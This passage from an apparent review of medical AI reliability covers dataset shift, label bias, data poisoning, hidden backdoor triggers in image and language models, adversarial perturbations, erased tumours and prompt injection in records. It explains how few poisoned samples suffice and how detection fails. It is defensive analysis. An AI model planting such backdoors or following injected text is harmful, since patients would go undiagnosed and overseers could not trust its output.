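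Other reported shifts have also increased false positives. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose false positives increased over time. A clinic notices within days when its software recalls twice as many people, whereas a missed cancer may surface two years later at another hospital, so the published cases probably underrepresent shifts that cause missed diagnoses.

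Not every model deteriorates. An often-quoted study found that performance declined over time in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets. *High Time for Pathology AI* (November 2026) warns that the combinations came from many fields and that the figure doesn't estimate how many pathology tools will get worse.

### Correcting the threshold without labels

When a new scanner moves the scores but the model still ranks patients well, a hospital can repair the damage without knowing anyone's diagnosis. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, do it by matching distributions. They record the scores from a reference scanner, collect scores from the new one, and give each new score s the value

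s′ = F_ref⁻¹(F_new(s)),

where F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. A score at the 90th percentile on the new scanner becomes the score at the 90th percentile on the old one. In the worked example this adds 1 to every score and restores the sensitivity of 92%.

Researchers trained a breast cancer model, set its threshold on images from a Hologic scanner, and tested a correction for scanner differences on three other makes. On an IMS Giotto scanner, the correction raised Youden's J from 0.295 to 0.651. On the Siemens and GE scanners, it restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity, but J hardly changed because it weights the two equally. About 250 cases from the new scanner were enough, and 500 cases, which many screening sites could collect in days, gave nearly the best result. Some of the researchers worked for Kheiron, the company behind Mia.

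The method has limits, which Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge. It keeps patients in the same order, so it can't help if the new images make sick and healthy patients harder to tell apart. It also assumes that prevalence has stayed roughly the same. Suppose the scanner in the worked example never changed, but an outbreak raised prevalence from 10% to 30%. Scores would rise because more people were ill, but the correction would treat the rise as a scanner effect and lower the scores until the model flagged 34% of patients, as before. This would reduce sensitivity from 92% to about 81%, more than doubling the false negative rate.

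The correction would miss a shift confined to a rare subtype. If an update makes it harder to see the signs of a variant that one patient in 200 has, the overall distribution of scores barely changes, so the correction has almost nothing to match.

It therefore matters why the scores changed, because the wrong remedy can make performance worse. Statistical tests can detect a change, but a new scanner and a new prevalence can alter the scores in similar ways, as the 2024 paper on identifying shifts points out. For pathology, *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* (2026) suggests running the same slides through the old and new systems and comparing the AI's output. The patients are identical, so neither prevalence nor selection can explain a difference. Radiologists can't routinely X-ray people twice for this purpose, but if a hospital has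 kept the raw image data, it could in principle process the data with both versions of a scanner's software.

### When a model shapes its own later data

A model can cause dataset shift once a hospital uses it, because its output influences which patients get further tests. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) points out that doctors often learn the outcome only for patients who received follow-up, and that the model may have influenced who received it.

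The model described earlier finds 874 of 950 patients with the common form of a disease but only 5 of 50 with the rare form. If only flagged patients get a confirmatory test and the hospital records everyone else as healthy, the records will contain 879 cases, all flagged by the model, and the model's measured sensitivity will be 100%. The records will also label 45 of the 50 patients with the rare form as healthy. A new model trained on them would minimise its penalty by giving such patients a score of 0.1 or lower. It would then probably flag even fewer of them, making the next set of labels less accurate.

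Some missed patients return with symptoms and get the right diagnosis. If someone links that diagnosis to the earlier scan, they can correct the scan's label. In the breast screening study by Kelly and colleagues, for example, the AI's sensitivity was 91% when they counted only the cancers that screening had found, but 54% when they followed the women for 39 months and added cancers that appeared between screenings or at the next one. The lower figure understates the AI's performance, because some of those cancers were invisible or absent at the time of the scan. Radiologists decided who got further tests in that study, but an AI that took over the decision would filter the labels in the same way.

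Treatment creates a different feedback loop. Suppose 40% of patients with a certain pattern of blood results deteriorate. A model flags these patients, doctors treat them early, and only 10% deteriorate. A new model fitted to these records estimates their risk at 10% and doesn't flag them. If doctors then stop treating such patients early, 40% deteriorate again, this time without a warning. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) shows mathematically that performance can worsen even as the methods for fitting the model improve.

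A model can also appear to get worse because doctors use its warnings to prevent harm. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) simulated doctors who acted on a hospital model's warnings and prevented some of the harm. The more often they acted and the better the treatment worked, the further the model's measured AUROC fell, although the model had not changed. A hospital that didn't account for this effect might retrain or abandon a model that was preventing harm. The problem mainly affects models that predict future events, such as sepsis, rather than those that detect existing conditions, because treatment after a scan can't change whether a tumour was present at the time.

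Developers often extract training labels for image-reading AI from written reports, so when AI writes those reports, its output can become training data for later models. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained a model to write reports on 9,781 chest X-rays. They then trained a fresh copy on real X-rays paired only with the first model's reports, and repeated this for four generations. False reassurance, meaning a report of "no acute findings" when a critical abnormality was present, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Detection of fluid around the lungs fell from 83% to almost zero. The exact numbers warrant some caution because the paper's figures for collapsed lungs contradict each other: detection falls from 82% to 30% in one passage, but in another the model reports the condition in 95% of all images.

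An earlier theoretical paper, *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), helps explain the direction of the change. It found that retraining on a model's own output is more stable when that output resembles samples from the real data. For example, if 30% of a set of similar X-rays show a faint abnormality, a model that mentions it in 30% of its reports preserves its frequency in the next training set. If the model instead always writes the most likely report, it never mentions the abnormality, and the next model has no examples of it to learn from.

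The experiment was harsher than hospital practice, since every generation after the first trained only on AI-written reports that nobody had corrected. But nearly a third of US hospitals already use generative AI in clinical work, according to figures that He and colleagues cite, and a report that a radiologist merely approved may enter a later dataset as if the radiologist had written it. Adding more AI-written reports didn't stop the decline. Mixing in human-written reports slowed it, and filtering out the poorest AI-written ones helped further. A developer can do this only if the records show who or what wrote each report.

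## Corrupted training data: wrong labels and hidden triggers

AI-written reports are only one source of wrong labels. Doctors may have under-recorded a disease in one group of patients for years, or someone may have changed the labels on purpose. In either case, the model learns to repeat the error.

### Labels that under-record disease in one group

Doctors miss some diseases more often in some groups than in others. Black Americans with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, for example, are more likely than white Americans to go undiagnosed. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tests whether models have a similar bias. The researchers trained models on three American collections of chest X-rays, separately and then combined (707,626 images), to score individual diseases and "no finding".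 They counted a sick patient as underdiagnosed if the model reported no finding, so their underdiagnosis rate is a false negative rate for all the listed diseases together.

Only MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, recorded race and insurance. Its underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert, a collection from Stanford. But in the NIH collection, the rates were highest among men and people over 80, though it had few patients that old. More recent models also underdiagnose some groups more than others. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a difference of around 20%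 in underdiagnosis between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 in MIMIC-CXR.

The groups in which disease was missed more often generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that this points to selective underdiagnosis, because noise alone would increase both kinds of error.

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied that the same pattern would appear if disease were more common in some groups than in others. In CheXpert, 9% of Black women over 40 had no finding, compared with 21% of those under 40. A model that can estimate age from the image will use this difference, just as the pneumonia models used the difference between hospitals. If two X-rays contain equally strong evidence, the model will put the odds of "no finding" about 2.7 times as high for the younger woman. With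 one threshold for everyone, it will miss more of the sick younger women and raise fewer false alarms among the healthy ones, even if every label is correct.

Another result in the 2021 study fits this explanation. The false omission rate, the share of "no finding" results that were wrong, tended to be lower for women than for men and for younger patients than for older ones, because fewer women and younger patients were ill. But Bernhardt and colleagues gave figures only for age, sex and race in one collection, so they didn't show that prevalence explains the gap for Medicaid patients. Whatever the cause of the gaps, the model still misses some young women who are ill.

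Their other objection is that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each collection at random into training and test sets, so any bias in the training labels was also in the test labels. Suppose doctors recorded only the obvious cases of pneumonia in one group. A biased model would learn to call the faint cases healthy, and the test would count those answers as correct while counting a fair model's detections of the same cases as false alarms. Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that such a test can't distinguish a biased model from biased data.

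This is right in general, but it doesn't explain the result very well. In the pneumonia example, the test hides misses in the underserved group, whereas the study found more misses there. If the labels are biased this way, the true gap may be larger than the measured one. Wrong labels scattered at random within a group, by contrast, could lower the model's scores for the obvious cases too.

The labels were unreliable. Software had extracted most of them from radiologists' reports, and its "no finding" labels in CheXpert had an F1 score of only 0.76 against radiologists' own readings, where 1 is perfect. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warned that their labels might contain the bias they were looking for. The remedy depends on the cause. Developers can correct for prevalence by reweighting the data or adjusting thresholds, but Bernhardt and colleagues argue that if the labels are wrong, relabeling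 the images by hand is the most effective remedy and perhaps the only one.

### Why some groups bear the whole error

When doctors under-record a disease in one group, the resulting model may miss more disease in that group. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) showed that this depends on whether the model can identify members of the group from their images.

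Let x be an image, y the label and a the patient's group. By the law of total probability, the share of positive labels among training images that look like x is

P(y | x) = Σₐ P(y | x, a) P(a | x).

The model learns to approximate the left-hand side, which is an average of the labelling habits for each group, weighted by the probability that a patient with this image belongs to that group.

Suppose a disease is unmistakable on an image, so a model trained on correct labels would give every diseased patient a probability of 1. One group supplies 10% of the diseased cases, and 60% of those cases are labeled healthy. If the image also shows group membership, the model learns a probability of 0.4 for diseased patients in the group and 1 for all other diseased patients. At a threshold of 0.5, it misses every diseased patient in the group and none outside it.

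If the image contains no clue about group membership, the model has to give all diseased patients the same probability, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94. It then misses none of them, even though the labels are as wrong as before.

Most real cases are in between. If the image implies a probability q that a diseased patient belongs to the mislabelled group, the model learns 1 − 0.6q. This drops below 0.5 once q exceeds about 0.83, so the model can miss a patient even when the image leaves some doubt about group membership. The group's size also matters. If it supplied 90% of the diseased cases and the image revealed nothing about membership, the model would learn 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46 for every diseased patient and miss them all.

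Jones and colleagues tested the theory on skin photographs, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. They first trained models to predict which group a patient belonged to. The AUROC ranged from 0.642 for predicting sex from retinal photographs to 0.986 for predicting sex from chest X-rays. For chest X-rays, it was above 0.9 for age, sex and race. They then changed the labels of 25% of the diseased patients in one group to healthy, trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and compared them on test images with unaltered labels.

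When the AUROC for recognising the group was below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. As groups became easier to recognise, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy, while the other group was mostly unharmed. The exception was sex in MIMIC-CXR, where mislabelling women also reduced accuracy for men. The researchers think the model had learned separate rules for the two sexes and so had less data for each.

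In the worked example, mislabelling only 25% of a group would do no harm, because the learned probability would be 0.75, still above the threshold. But real images are less clear, and one that would get a probability of 0.6 from a model trained on correct labels would get 0.45 from a model trained on the wrong ones, which is below the threshold.

The result also means that comparing accuracy between groups can fail to reveal mislabelling. If the model can't recognise the mislabelled group, any loss of accuracy affects all groups about equally, so the model looks fair. The danger to the mislabelled group is greater with chest X-rays, because models recognise age, sex and race from them so well that they are likely to miss disease in a group where it was under-recorded.

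### Changing one group's labels on purpose

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what a model learns. Kulkarni and colleagues relabelled pneumonia as "no finding" in one patient group at a time. They targeted 17 groups: two defined by sex, five by age and ten by both. They changed 0, 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of a group's pneumonia labels and left the test labels unchanged.

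To compare groups, the researchers measured how steeply the gap between each group's false negative rate and the overall rate grew as they changed more labels. Women scored 3.91 on this scale and men 3.59. Among the age groups, patients under 20 were the most vulnerable at 3.85, and those aged 40 to 60 were the least at 0.94. The scale ranks groups by vulnerability but doesn't measure how many more patients the model missed.

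The damage also spread to similar patients, as the theory predicts when a model can't fully separate two groups. Relabelling boys and young men under 20 harmed girls and young women of the same age almost as much (2.45, compared with 3.16 for the males). Unexpectedly, relabelling the young female patients harmed the young males (1.99) but apparently not the young females (−0.18). Small samples may explain this, since the researchers warn that their measure can be wrong for small groups.

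The bias carried over to CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, two datasets the researchers had not used for training. The score for women was 3.18 in CheXpert and 3.12 in MIMIC-CXR. For patients aged 60 to 80, it barely changed, falling from 2.54 to 2.45 in CheXpert and 2.41 in MIMIC-CXR, even though this group made up 23% of the training dataset and about 40% of the other two. Testing at another hospital would therefore not weaken the effect.

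The attack on patients under 20 seemed to vanish in the outside collections because these contained no children. A hospital that tested the model only on adults would likewise have no evidence about how it performed on the patients the model had been trained to miss.

The paper's title calls these attacks "undetectable", which is too strong. Kulkarni and colleagues mean that the model's performance falls for one group but changes little overall. This is plausible for a small group, but if a group accounts for half of all pneumonia cases, missing all of them halves the overall sensitivity. Comparing false negative rates by age and sex should reveal the attack even for a small group, provided the test labels are correct and the group is not too small.

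But the test labels may also be wrong if a developer sets aside part of a corrupted collection for testing. If every pneumonia case in a group is labelled "no finding", the test set has no recorded cases in that group, and the developer cannot calculate sensitivity for it. A check by age and sex would also miss an attack on an unlabelled subtype of the disease, which is another case of hidden stratification.

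The experiment had other limits. The researchers excluded patients over 80 from the main results because there were too few, and they attacked only one group at a time. The training set was also small, so some of the errors on outside X-rays may have come from ordinary poor generalisation.

### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a learned response that appears only when an input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. A pneumonia model with a backdoor might classify ordinary X-rays as well as any other model but label any X-ray that contains the trigger "normal".

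Testing on clean data can't reveal a backdoor. If no test image contains the trigger, a model with a backdoor can give the same answers as a model without one. A larger clean test set doesn't help, and neither does breaking down the results by age, sex or subtype, because the trigger is missing from every group.

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) corrupted 1% of a training set of 4,708 small chest X-rays, or about 47 images. The model then gave the attacker's chosen answer on 98.9% of test images with the trigger, compared with 2.9% for models trained on clean data. Accuracy on ordinary test images did not reveal the backdoor, since it was 86.9% with the backdoor and 86.6% without it. When he corrupted 10% of the images, average accuracy fell to 75.6%, though it varied widely between runs, so a larger attack may be easier to detect.

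The formula from Jones and colleagues helps explain why so few images are enough. Images with the trigger form a group that the model can recognise perfectly and whose labels are almost all wrong. The model learns about that group from the labels within it, which don't change when thousands of clean images are added to the rest of the data. An attacker who relabels patients of a certain age and sex has a harder task, because the correct labels of other patients in the group keep the learned probability higher.

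### False medical text in language models

Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the public web. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack by planting false medical information in The Pile, a widely used training collection. Models gave more harmful answers even when only 0.001% of their training data was misinformation. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, the corrupted models could still do well on standard benchmark tests.

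This attack doesn't need a trigger. A benchmark can miss it if none of the questions cover the subjects on which the model has learned something false. The supplement to the study by Alber and colleagues shows that depression, strokes and blood pressure come up often in The Pile, while the names of specific drugs are among the rarest medical terms. A model that has learned false facts about a disease could fail to suggest it as a diagnosis, but the researchers measured harmful medical content, not missed diagnoses.

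Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that, for one kind of backdoor, a larger training collection does not dilute the effect of poisoned documents. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The larger models were trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the text, intended to make the model produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger.

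The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share when the researchers adapted existing models using 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples. Larger models need fewer examples to learn, which may offset the extra clean text.

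The experiment didn't involve medicine, and producing gibberish is a simpler behaviour than overlooking one disease. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. The gibberish result is good evidence against relying on dilution, but it doesn't establish that 250 documents could make a medical model miss a disease.

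### Measured figures and scenarios

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) drew on 41 studies in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* to assess the danger to medical AI as a whole. In their summary, they report experimental evidence that attackers with as few as 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health care AI, usually with a success rate of at least 60%. They also report that detection commonly takes 6 to 12 months, but this figure is an estimate.

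Most of the experiments were not medical. The review reports success rates of 70% to 95% with 100 to 500 poisoned images for the common type of image-reading network, but the tests mainly used standard collections of everyday photographs, along with some medical images. The figures for language models come from general text benchmarks and simulated feedback. Both sets of figures measure what such models can learn, not how often an attack on a hospital's system would succeed.

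Abtahi and colleagues state that the eight attack scenarios in their review are hypothetical, and they rate their confidence in each as medium or low. They used expert judgement to estimate the time to detection, the number of hospitals affected and the harm to patients, so a figure such as "6 to 12 months" is not a measurement from a real attack.

It is doubtful that an insider could make a model miss pneumonia in particular demographic groups by adding 250 to 300 poisoned images to a million, as one scenario supposes. Suppose that 5% of the images show pneumonia and a tenth of those, or 5,000, belong to the target group. Changing 250 labels would mislabel only 5% of the group's cases, and the learned probability in the earlier example would fall from 1 to 0.95, which would cause few misses. A backdoor might work with 250 images, but only for patients whose images contain the trigger. The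 scenario assumes that the small number of images needed for a backdoor can have the broad effect of relabelling a whole group, and the evidence on backdoors doesn't support that.

### Shared base models and training across hospitals

Many developers adapt a foundation model that someone else has made. If that model contains a backdoor, every product built on it might inherit the backdoor. Abtahi and colleagues describe a scenario in which this affects 50 to 200 institutions at once. This range is an estimate, but the concern that backdoors could spread between models has some experimental support.

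In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors in learned prompts. A learned prompt is a small set of numbers that adapts a base model to a task without changing the model itself. Its small size makes it easy to share. The researchers tested four medical base models on six collections of chest X-rays and tissue images. The backdoors worked on 82% to 100% of test images with the trigger, usually with little change in accuracy on clean images.

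The researchers then moved the prompt and trigger, unchanged, to a different base model. When they moved them from MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP, the backdoor's success rate was less than 10 percentage points below that of a backdoor made for BioMedCLIP. The drop was much larger in the other direction. For two models that read tissue images, how well the backdoor transferred depended on the image collection. A hospital therefore can't assume that using a different base model will protect it from a corrupted prompt, though sometimes it will.

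Hospitals can also train a model together without sharing patient data, a method called federated learning. Each hospital trains a copy on its own patients' data and sends the changes in the model's internal numbers to a central server, which combines them. This protects privacy, but it also prevents anyone outside a hospital from checking the labels it used.

Abtahi and colleagues list a success rate of at least 60% for an attack, simulated with a language model, in which one dishonest participant corrupted 250 of its own 10,000 samples. They also describe a hypothetical case in which one corrupted hospital in a network of 20 to 50 makes the shared model miss rare cancers at every hospital. Their advice is somewhat inconsistent. They name robust aggregation, which reduces the influence of unusual contributions, as the main defence in the hospital case, but elsewhere call it inadequate against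 sophisticated attacks.

### Tracing and rereading the data

Data provenance is a record of where each image and label came from and who changed it. Abtahi and colleagues recommend it for base models and historical records, and Alber and colleagues call for it in language models, but neither team measured how many attacks it would stop. It may be most useful after corrupted data is discovered, when a developer needs to find everything else from the same source, remove it and retrain the model. It offers less protection against an authorised employee, whose false entry looks like any other, and none against an honest doctor who underdiagnoses a group of patients.

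In a label audit, experts reread a sample of the images, preferably without seeing the original labels. How well this works depends on how concentrated the errors are. Suppose 1,000 of a group's 10,000 images show the disease, and 600 of those are labelled healthy. Then 6.25% of the group's 9,600 healthy labels are wrong, and experts who reread 100 of those images would expect to find about six errors. If 1% of the labels in other groups are wrong, a sample of 100 there would contain about one error.

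An audit is much less likely to find a backdoor. If 250 images in a million are corrupt, a random sample of 1,000 has a 22% chance of containing at least one. An audit can also fail if the auditors tend to miss the same conditions as the original doctors. A later biopsy or other test result would be better evidence than a second opinion on the same image.

In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of correcting only some of the labels. They trained a model to recognise dense breast tissue, which is not a disease but makes cancer harder to see. They grouped the images either by make of mammography machine, which the model could recognise perfectly, or into random thirds, which it couldn't. In one group at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the less extreme of two "dense" categories as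 not dense. They then chose the threshold that gave 10% false positives on a separate set of images, using either correct labels or labels with the same errors.

| Group with wrong labels | Share of images | Sensitivity with all labels correct | Training labels wrong, threshold labels correct | Both sets of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE | 8.3% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
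| Hologic | 89.0% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |
| Random third | 33.3% | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |

The sensitivities are for the mislabelled group. For Hologic, correcting the labels used to choose the threshold restored almost all the lost sensitivity without retraining. When those labels were wrong, many of the model's correct positives counted as false alarms, so the procedure set the threshold too high. For Fujifilm and GE, correcting the threshold labels helped only a little, because the shared threshold depended mostly on Hologic images. Developers with a small, recognisable group need to correct its training labels too, or give it its own threshold.

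Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn that small demographic groups provide too little data to set separate thresholds accurately, and that the number of thresholds multiplies when developers combine age, sex and race. Thresholds set by make of scanner would at least use clearly defined categories.

Privacy law complicates audits that compare patients across hospitals. Abtahi and colleagues say that American and European rules allow these security checks but require formal protocols. They say most institutions avoid large-scale searches for anomalies in identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules.

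### Searching for corrupted cases and comparing models

Statistical methods can detect poisoned images without anyone rereading them. Tamang combined two established methods that examine the numbers a trained network computes internally for each training image. One looks for images whose numbers differ from those of other images with the same label, and the other looks for a small, separate cluster within a label. A model with a backdoor processes poisoned images differently, so their numbers can stand out even when people see nothing wrong with the images.

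On the chest X-rays, the clustering method found at least 99.5% of the poisoned images on average, whether Tamang had corrupted 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. When the data was clean, it flagged none of the 4,708 images. The combined score separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of at least 0.996.

The same methods were less reliable on a collection of everyday photographs. Clustering found 91.6% of the poisoned images at a corruption rate of 1% and 96.0% at 5%, but none at 10%, where the combined AUROC was 0.545, barely better than chance. The backdoor still worked on 97.2% of test images with the trigger. Data may therefore be poisoned even when such a tool finds nothing.

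The success on X-rays also calls for caution, because the images were only 28 by 28 pixels and the attack was simple. The tool also needs the full training set as well as the model, and a hospital that buys a finished product usually doesn't have that training set. Kulkarni and colleagues cite an experiment with another label-poisoning attack, in which two standard methods failed and a newer one, SPECTRE, had moderate to high success. None of these results shows whether the methods can detect labels that someone has changed for patients of a particular age or sex, without adding a trigger.

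Developers who suspect a backdoor can try to remove it. Khan and colleagues trained a new prompt on a small set of clean images while pushing it away from the suspect prompt. Averaged over 12 combinations of model and image collection, the backdoor's success rate fell from 96% to 40%. In the best case it fell from 99.6% to 5.1%, but in the worst cases the backdoor still worked about two-thirds of the time. Some of the remaining successes are probably ordinary errors, since a model that often misreads clean images will sometimes give the attacker's answer by accident. Accuracy on clean images stayed about the same or improved in most cases. The repair helps, but not reliably enough to make a suspect prompt safe for patients.

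A hospital could also run several independently trained models on the same patients and investigate when their results differ. Abtahi and colleagues propose doing this with models from different vendors and with older versions of the same model. If one model starts labeling patients in a particular group healthy while the others detect disease, its training data deserve scrutiny. This could work without access to anyone's training data, but the proposal is untested. Abtahi and colleagues don't know how many alerts it would generate or how many would be false. They say expert radiologists already disagree on 3% to 5% of cases, so staff would have to look for patterns rather than investigate each disagreement.

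The models' errors also have to be independent. Two products from different companies may share a base model or a public training dataset, and a backdoor in the shared part could mislead both. If doctors everywhere have under-recorded a disease in the same group of patients, even models with no data in common may agree that a sick patient is healthy.

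## Scans and records altered at the time of diagnosis

A model trained on correct labels can still miss a disease if someone alters the scan or record it receives. A backdoor has to be planted during training, but these attacks work on ordinary models, and they don't change the model's results for other patients. One altered scan causes one miss, but the misses become systematic if the same person or program alters the scans or records of many patients with the same disease.

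| Alteration | What changes | What a clinician could notice | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | Many pixels, each by a tiny amount | Nothing odd, but the signs of disease are still visible | Training on perturbed images; signed images |
| Changed content | Part of the picture, such as a tumour that someone has erased | Sometimes an odd-looking image, but the signs of disease are gone | Signed images and access control |
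| Prompt injection | Text in a record or image, which a language model follows as an instruction | The text itself, if it is legible and the clinician reads the same material | Keeping document text apart from instructions; checking conclusions against findings |

### Changes too small to see

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to alter the model's output while looking harmless to people. Let x be an image, y its correct label and L(x, y) the training penalty described earlier. The attacker looks for the change d that solves

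maximise L(x + d, y), subject to |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i,

where ε is a bound too small for people to notice. Training adjusts the model to reduce the penalty, whereas the attack adjusts the image to increase it.

High accuracy doesn't prevent this, because accuracy is an average over the images that scanners actually produce, and x + d would almost never arise by chance. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, and changing any one pixel by ε moves the score by only 0.00004. If every pixel changes in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 50,176 × 0.00004, or about 2. That equals the difference between the average patient with the disease and the average healthy person in the earlier example of a scanner update. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and typically moves the score by √50,176 × 0.00004, or about 0.009.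 A developer who tested the model on noisy scans would therefore see almost no effect.

Real image models are more complicated than a weighted sum, but many of their parts behave like one. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2019) gives this as the usual explanation for the problem and says that poor or incomplete training isn't the cause.

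Their experiments are old but remain the clearest demonstration of this kind of attack. The team built three models to detect eye damage from diabetes in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and melanoma in skin photographs. They then altered the test images using either the model under attack or a separately trained model of the same design.

| Share of images classified correctly | Retina | Chest | Skin |
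|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Perturbed with access to the model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Perturbed without access to the model | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |

At 0% accuracy, the model missed every patient with the disease and flagged every patient without it. Its average confidence in these wrong answers was 100%, so a rule that sent uncertain cases to a doctor would not have caught them.

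The last row shows that the attack was less reliable when the attacker had no access to the skin model, failing on more than a third of images. That attacker still knew the model's design, and one who knew less would probably do worse. But Finlayson and colleagues point out that most successful medical image models adapt one of a few standard networks, so a product's design may be easy to guess.

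Later work found the same weakness elsewhere. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Breast Cancer Deep Learning Systems* (2023) reports that perturbations reduced a model's accuracy on images of breast tissue from 98.90% to 10.99%. *When Background Matters* (2026) gives examples of wrong diagnoses from six models that read both images and text, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on images ranging from mammograms to ultrasound scans. These examples show that such attacks can affect recent general-purpose models, but not how often they do.

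A clinician would notice nothing wrong with a perturbed image, but the disease is still visible in it, so a radiologist who reads the scan independently is as likely to find it as before. The danger is greatest when software reports scans as normal and nobody else looks at them. Finlayson and colleagues also tested visible patches, which reduced accuracy to below 10% on all three tasks, even when made without access to the model. Anyone who looked at the image would see the patch, so this attack depends even more on nobody reviewing the scan.

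### Training on perturbed images

Developers can defend a model by including the worst perturbations in its training. Instead of minimising the average penalty on the original images, they choose the model's internal numbers θ to minimise the average of

max L_θ(x + d, y), over all d with |dᵢ| ≤ ε.

This takes much more computing, because each training step includes a search for the most harmful d. It can also reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Finlayson and colleagues call this an ethical problem, since a hospital would accept some extra wrong diagnoses every day to protect against an attack that may never come.

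This defence could mainly harm patients whose disease appears only faintly on a scan. If an early tumour changes each pixel by less than ε, a model trained to ignore every change that small will also ignore the tumour. The model might then systematically miss early cases while its overall accuracy fell only slightly. Developers who use this defence should therefore measure its effect on faint disease separately.

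Adding random noise to the training images reduces accuracy less. With this defence, the model in the 2023 breast-tissue study lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images, achieving 98.08%. But random noise mostly cancels out, as in the example above, and a model that copes with it may still fail on a perturbation calculated to mislead it. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues saw no simple and general fix, and noted that other researchers had quickly broken several promising defences. They recommended more effort to protect the images.

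### Tumours erased from scans

An attacker can also change what the scan shows. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) used mammograms from 1,284 women at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center to train a cancer-detecting model and two image generators. One generator removed cancerous tissue from mammograms and the other inserted it.

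The detection model was mediocre, with an AUROC of 0.82, and correctly flagged 44 of 74 cancer images. After the generator removed the cancers, the model classified 42 of those 44 images as negative. When the generator inserted cancerous tissue into 319 images that the model had correctly classified as negative, the model flagged 209.

The researchers describe the model as fooled, but this failure differs somewhat from one caused by a perturbation. If an image no longer contains a cancer, "negative" is the correct reading of that image. A more accurate model would do no better, and might do worse, because its output would more reliably match what the altered image shows. The hospital needs to know whether the image is authentic.

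Radiologists were not very good at recognising altered mammograms. Five breast specialists looked at 436 mammograms, half of them altered, and said whether each was real. They recognised between 29% and 71% of the fakes. Experience didn't seem to help, since the best result came from a reader with seven years in breast imaging and the worst from one with 14. The team then showed the radiologists 100 pairs of real and altered images, with the differences marked in a third image, and tested them again on new mammograms. Before this training, the five readers recognised an average of 43% of the images with cancers removed, and afterwards they recognised 44%. Two readers improved a great deal, but the other three got worse.

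Even the best reader's performance would be of little use in a clinic. She recognised 71% of the fakes but also called 6% of real mammograms fake. If one mammogram in 10,000 were altered, she would raise about 600 false alarms for every 10,000 images and still have a 29% chance of missing the altered one. The experiment may also have been unrealistic because the images had reduced resolution and the radiologists were judging authenticity rather than looking for cancer.

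In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) added and removed lung cancers in three-dimensional CT scans. The three expert radiologists and the AI model they tested were all highly susceptible to the tampering. The software could alter a scan in milliseconds without human help, so it could in principle alter many patients' scans. The radiologists did somewhat better once they knew about the tampering, but they still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added cancers and 87% of those with cancers removed, according to *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021).

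It makes sense that removing a tumour from a scan is harder to detect than adding one. A biopsy or second scan would probably expose an added tumour, but a radiologist who sees no tumour has no reason to order another test, so the error may last until the patient develops symptoms.

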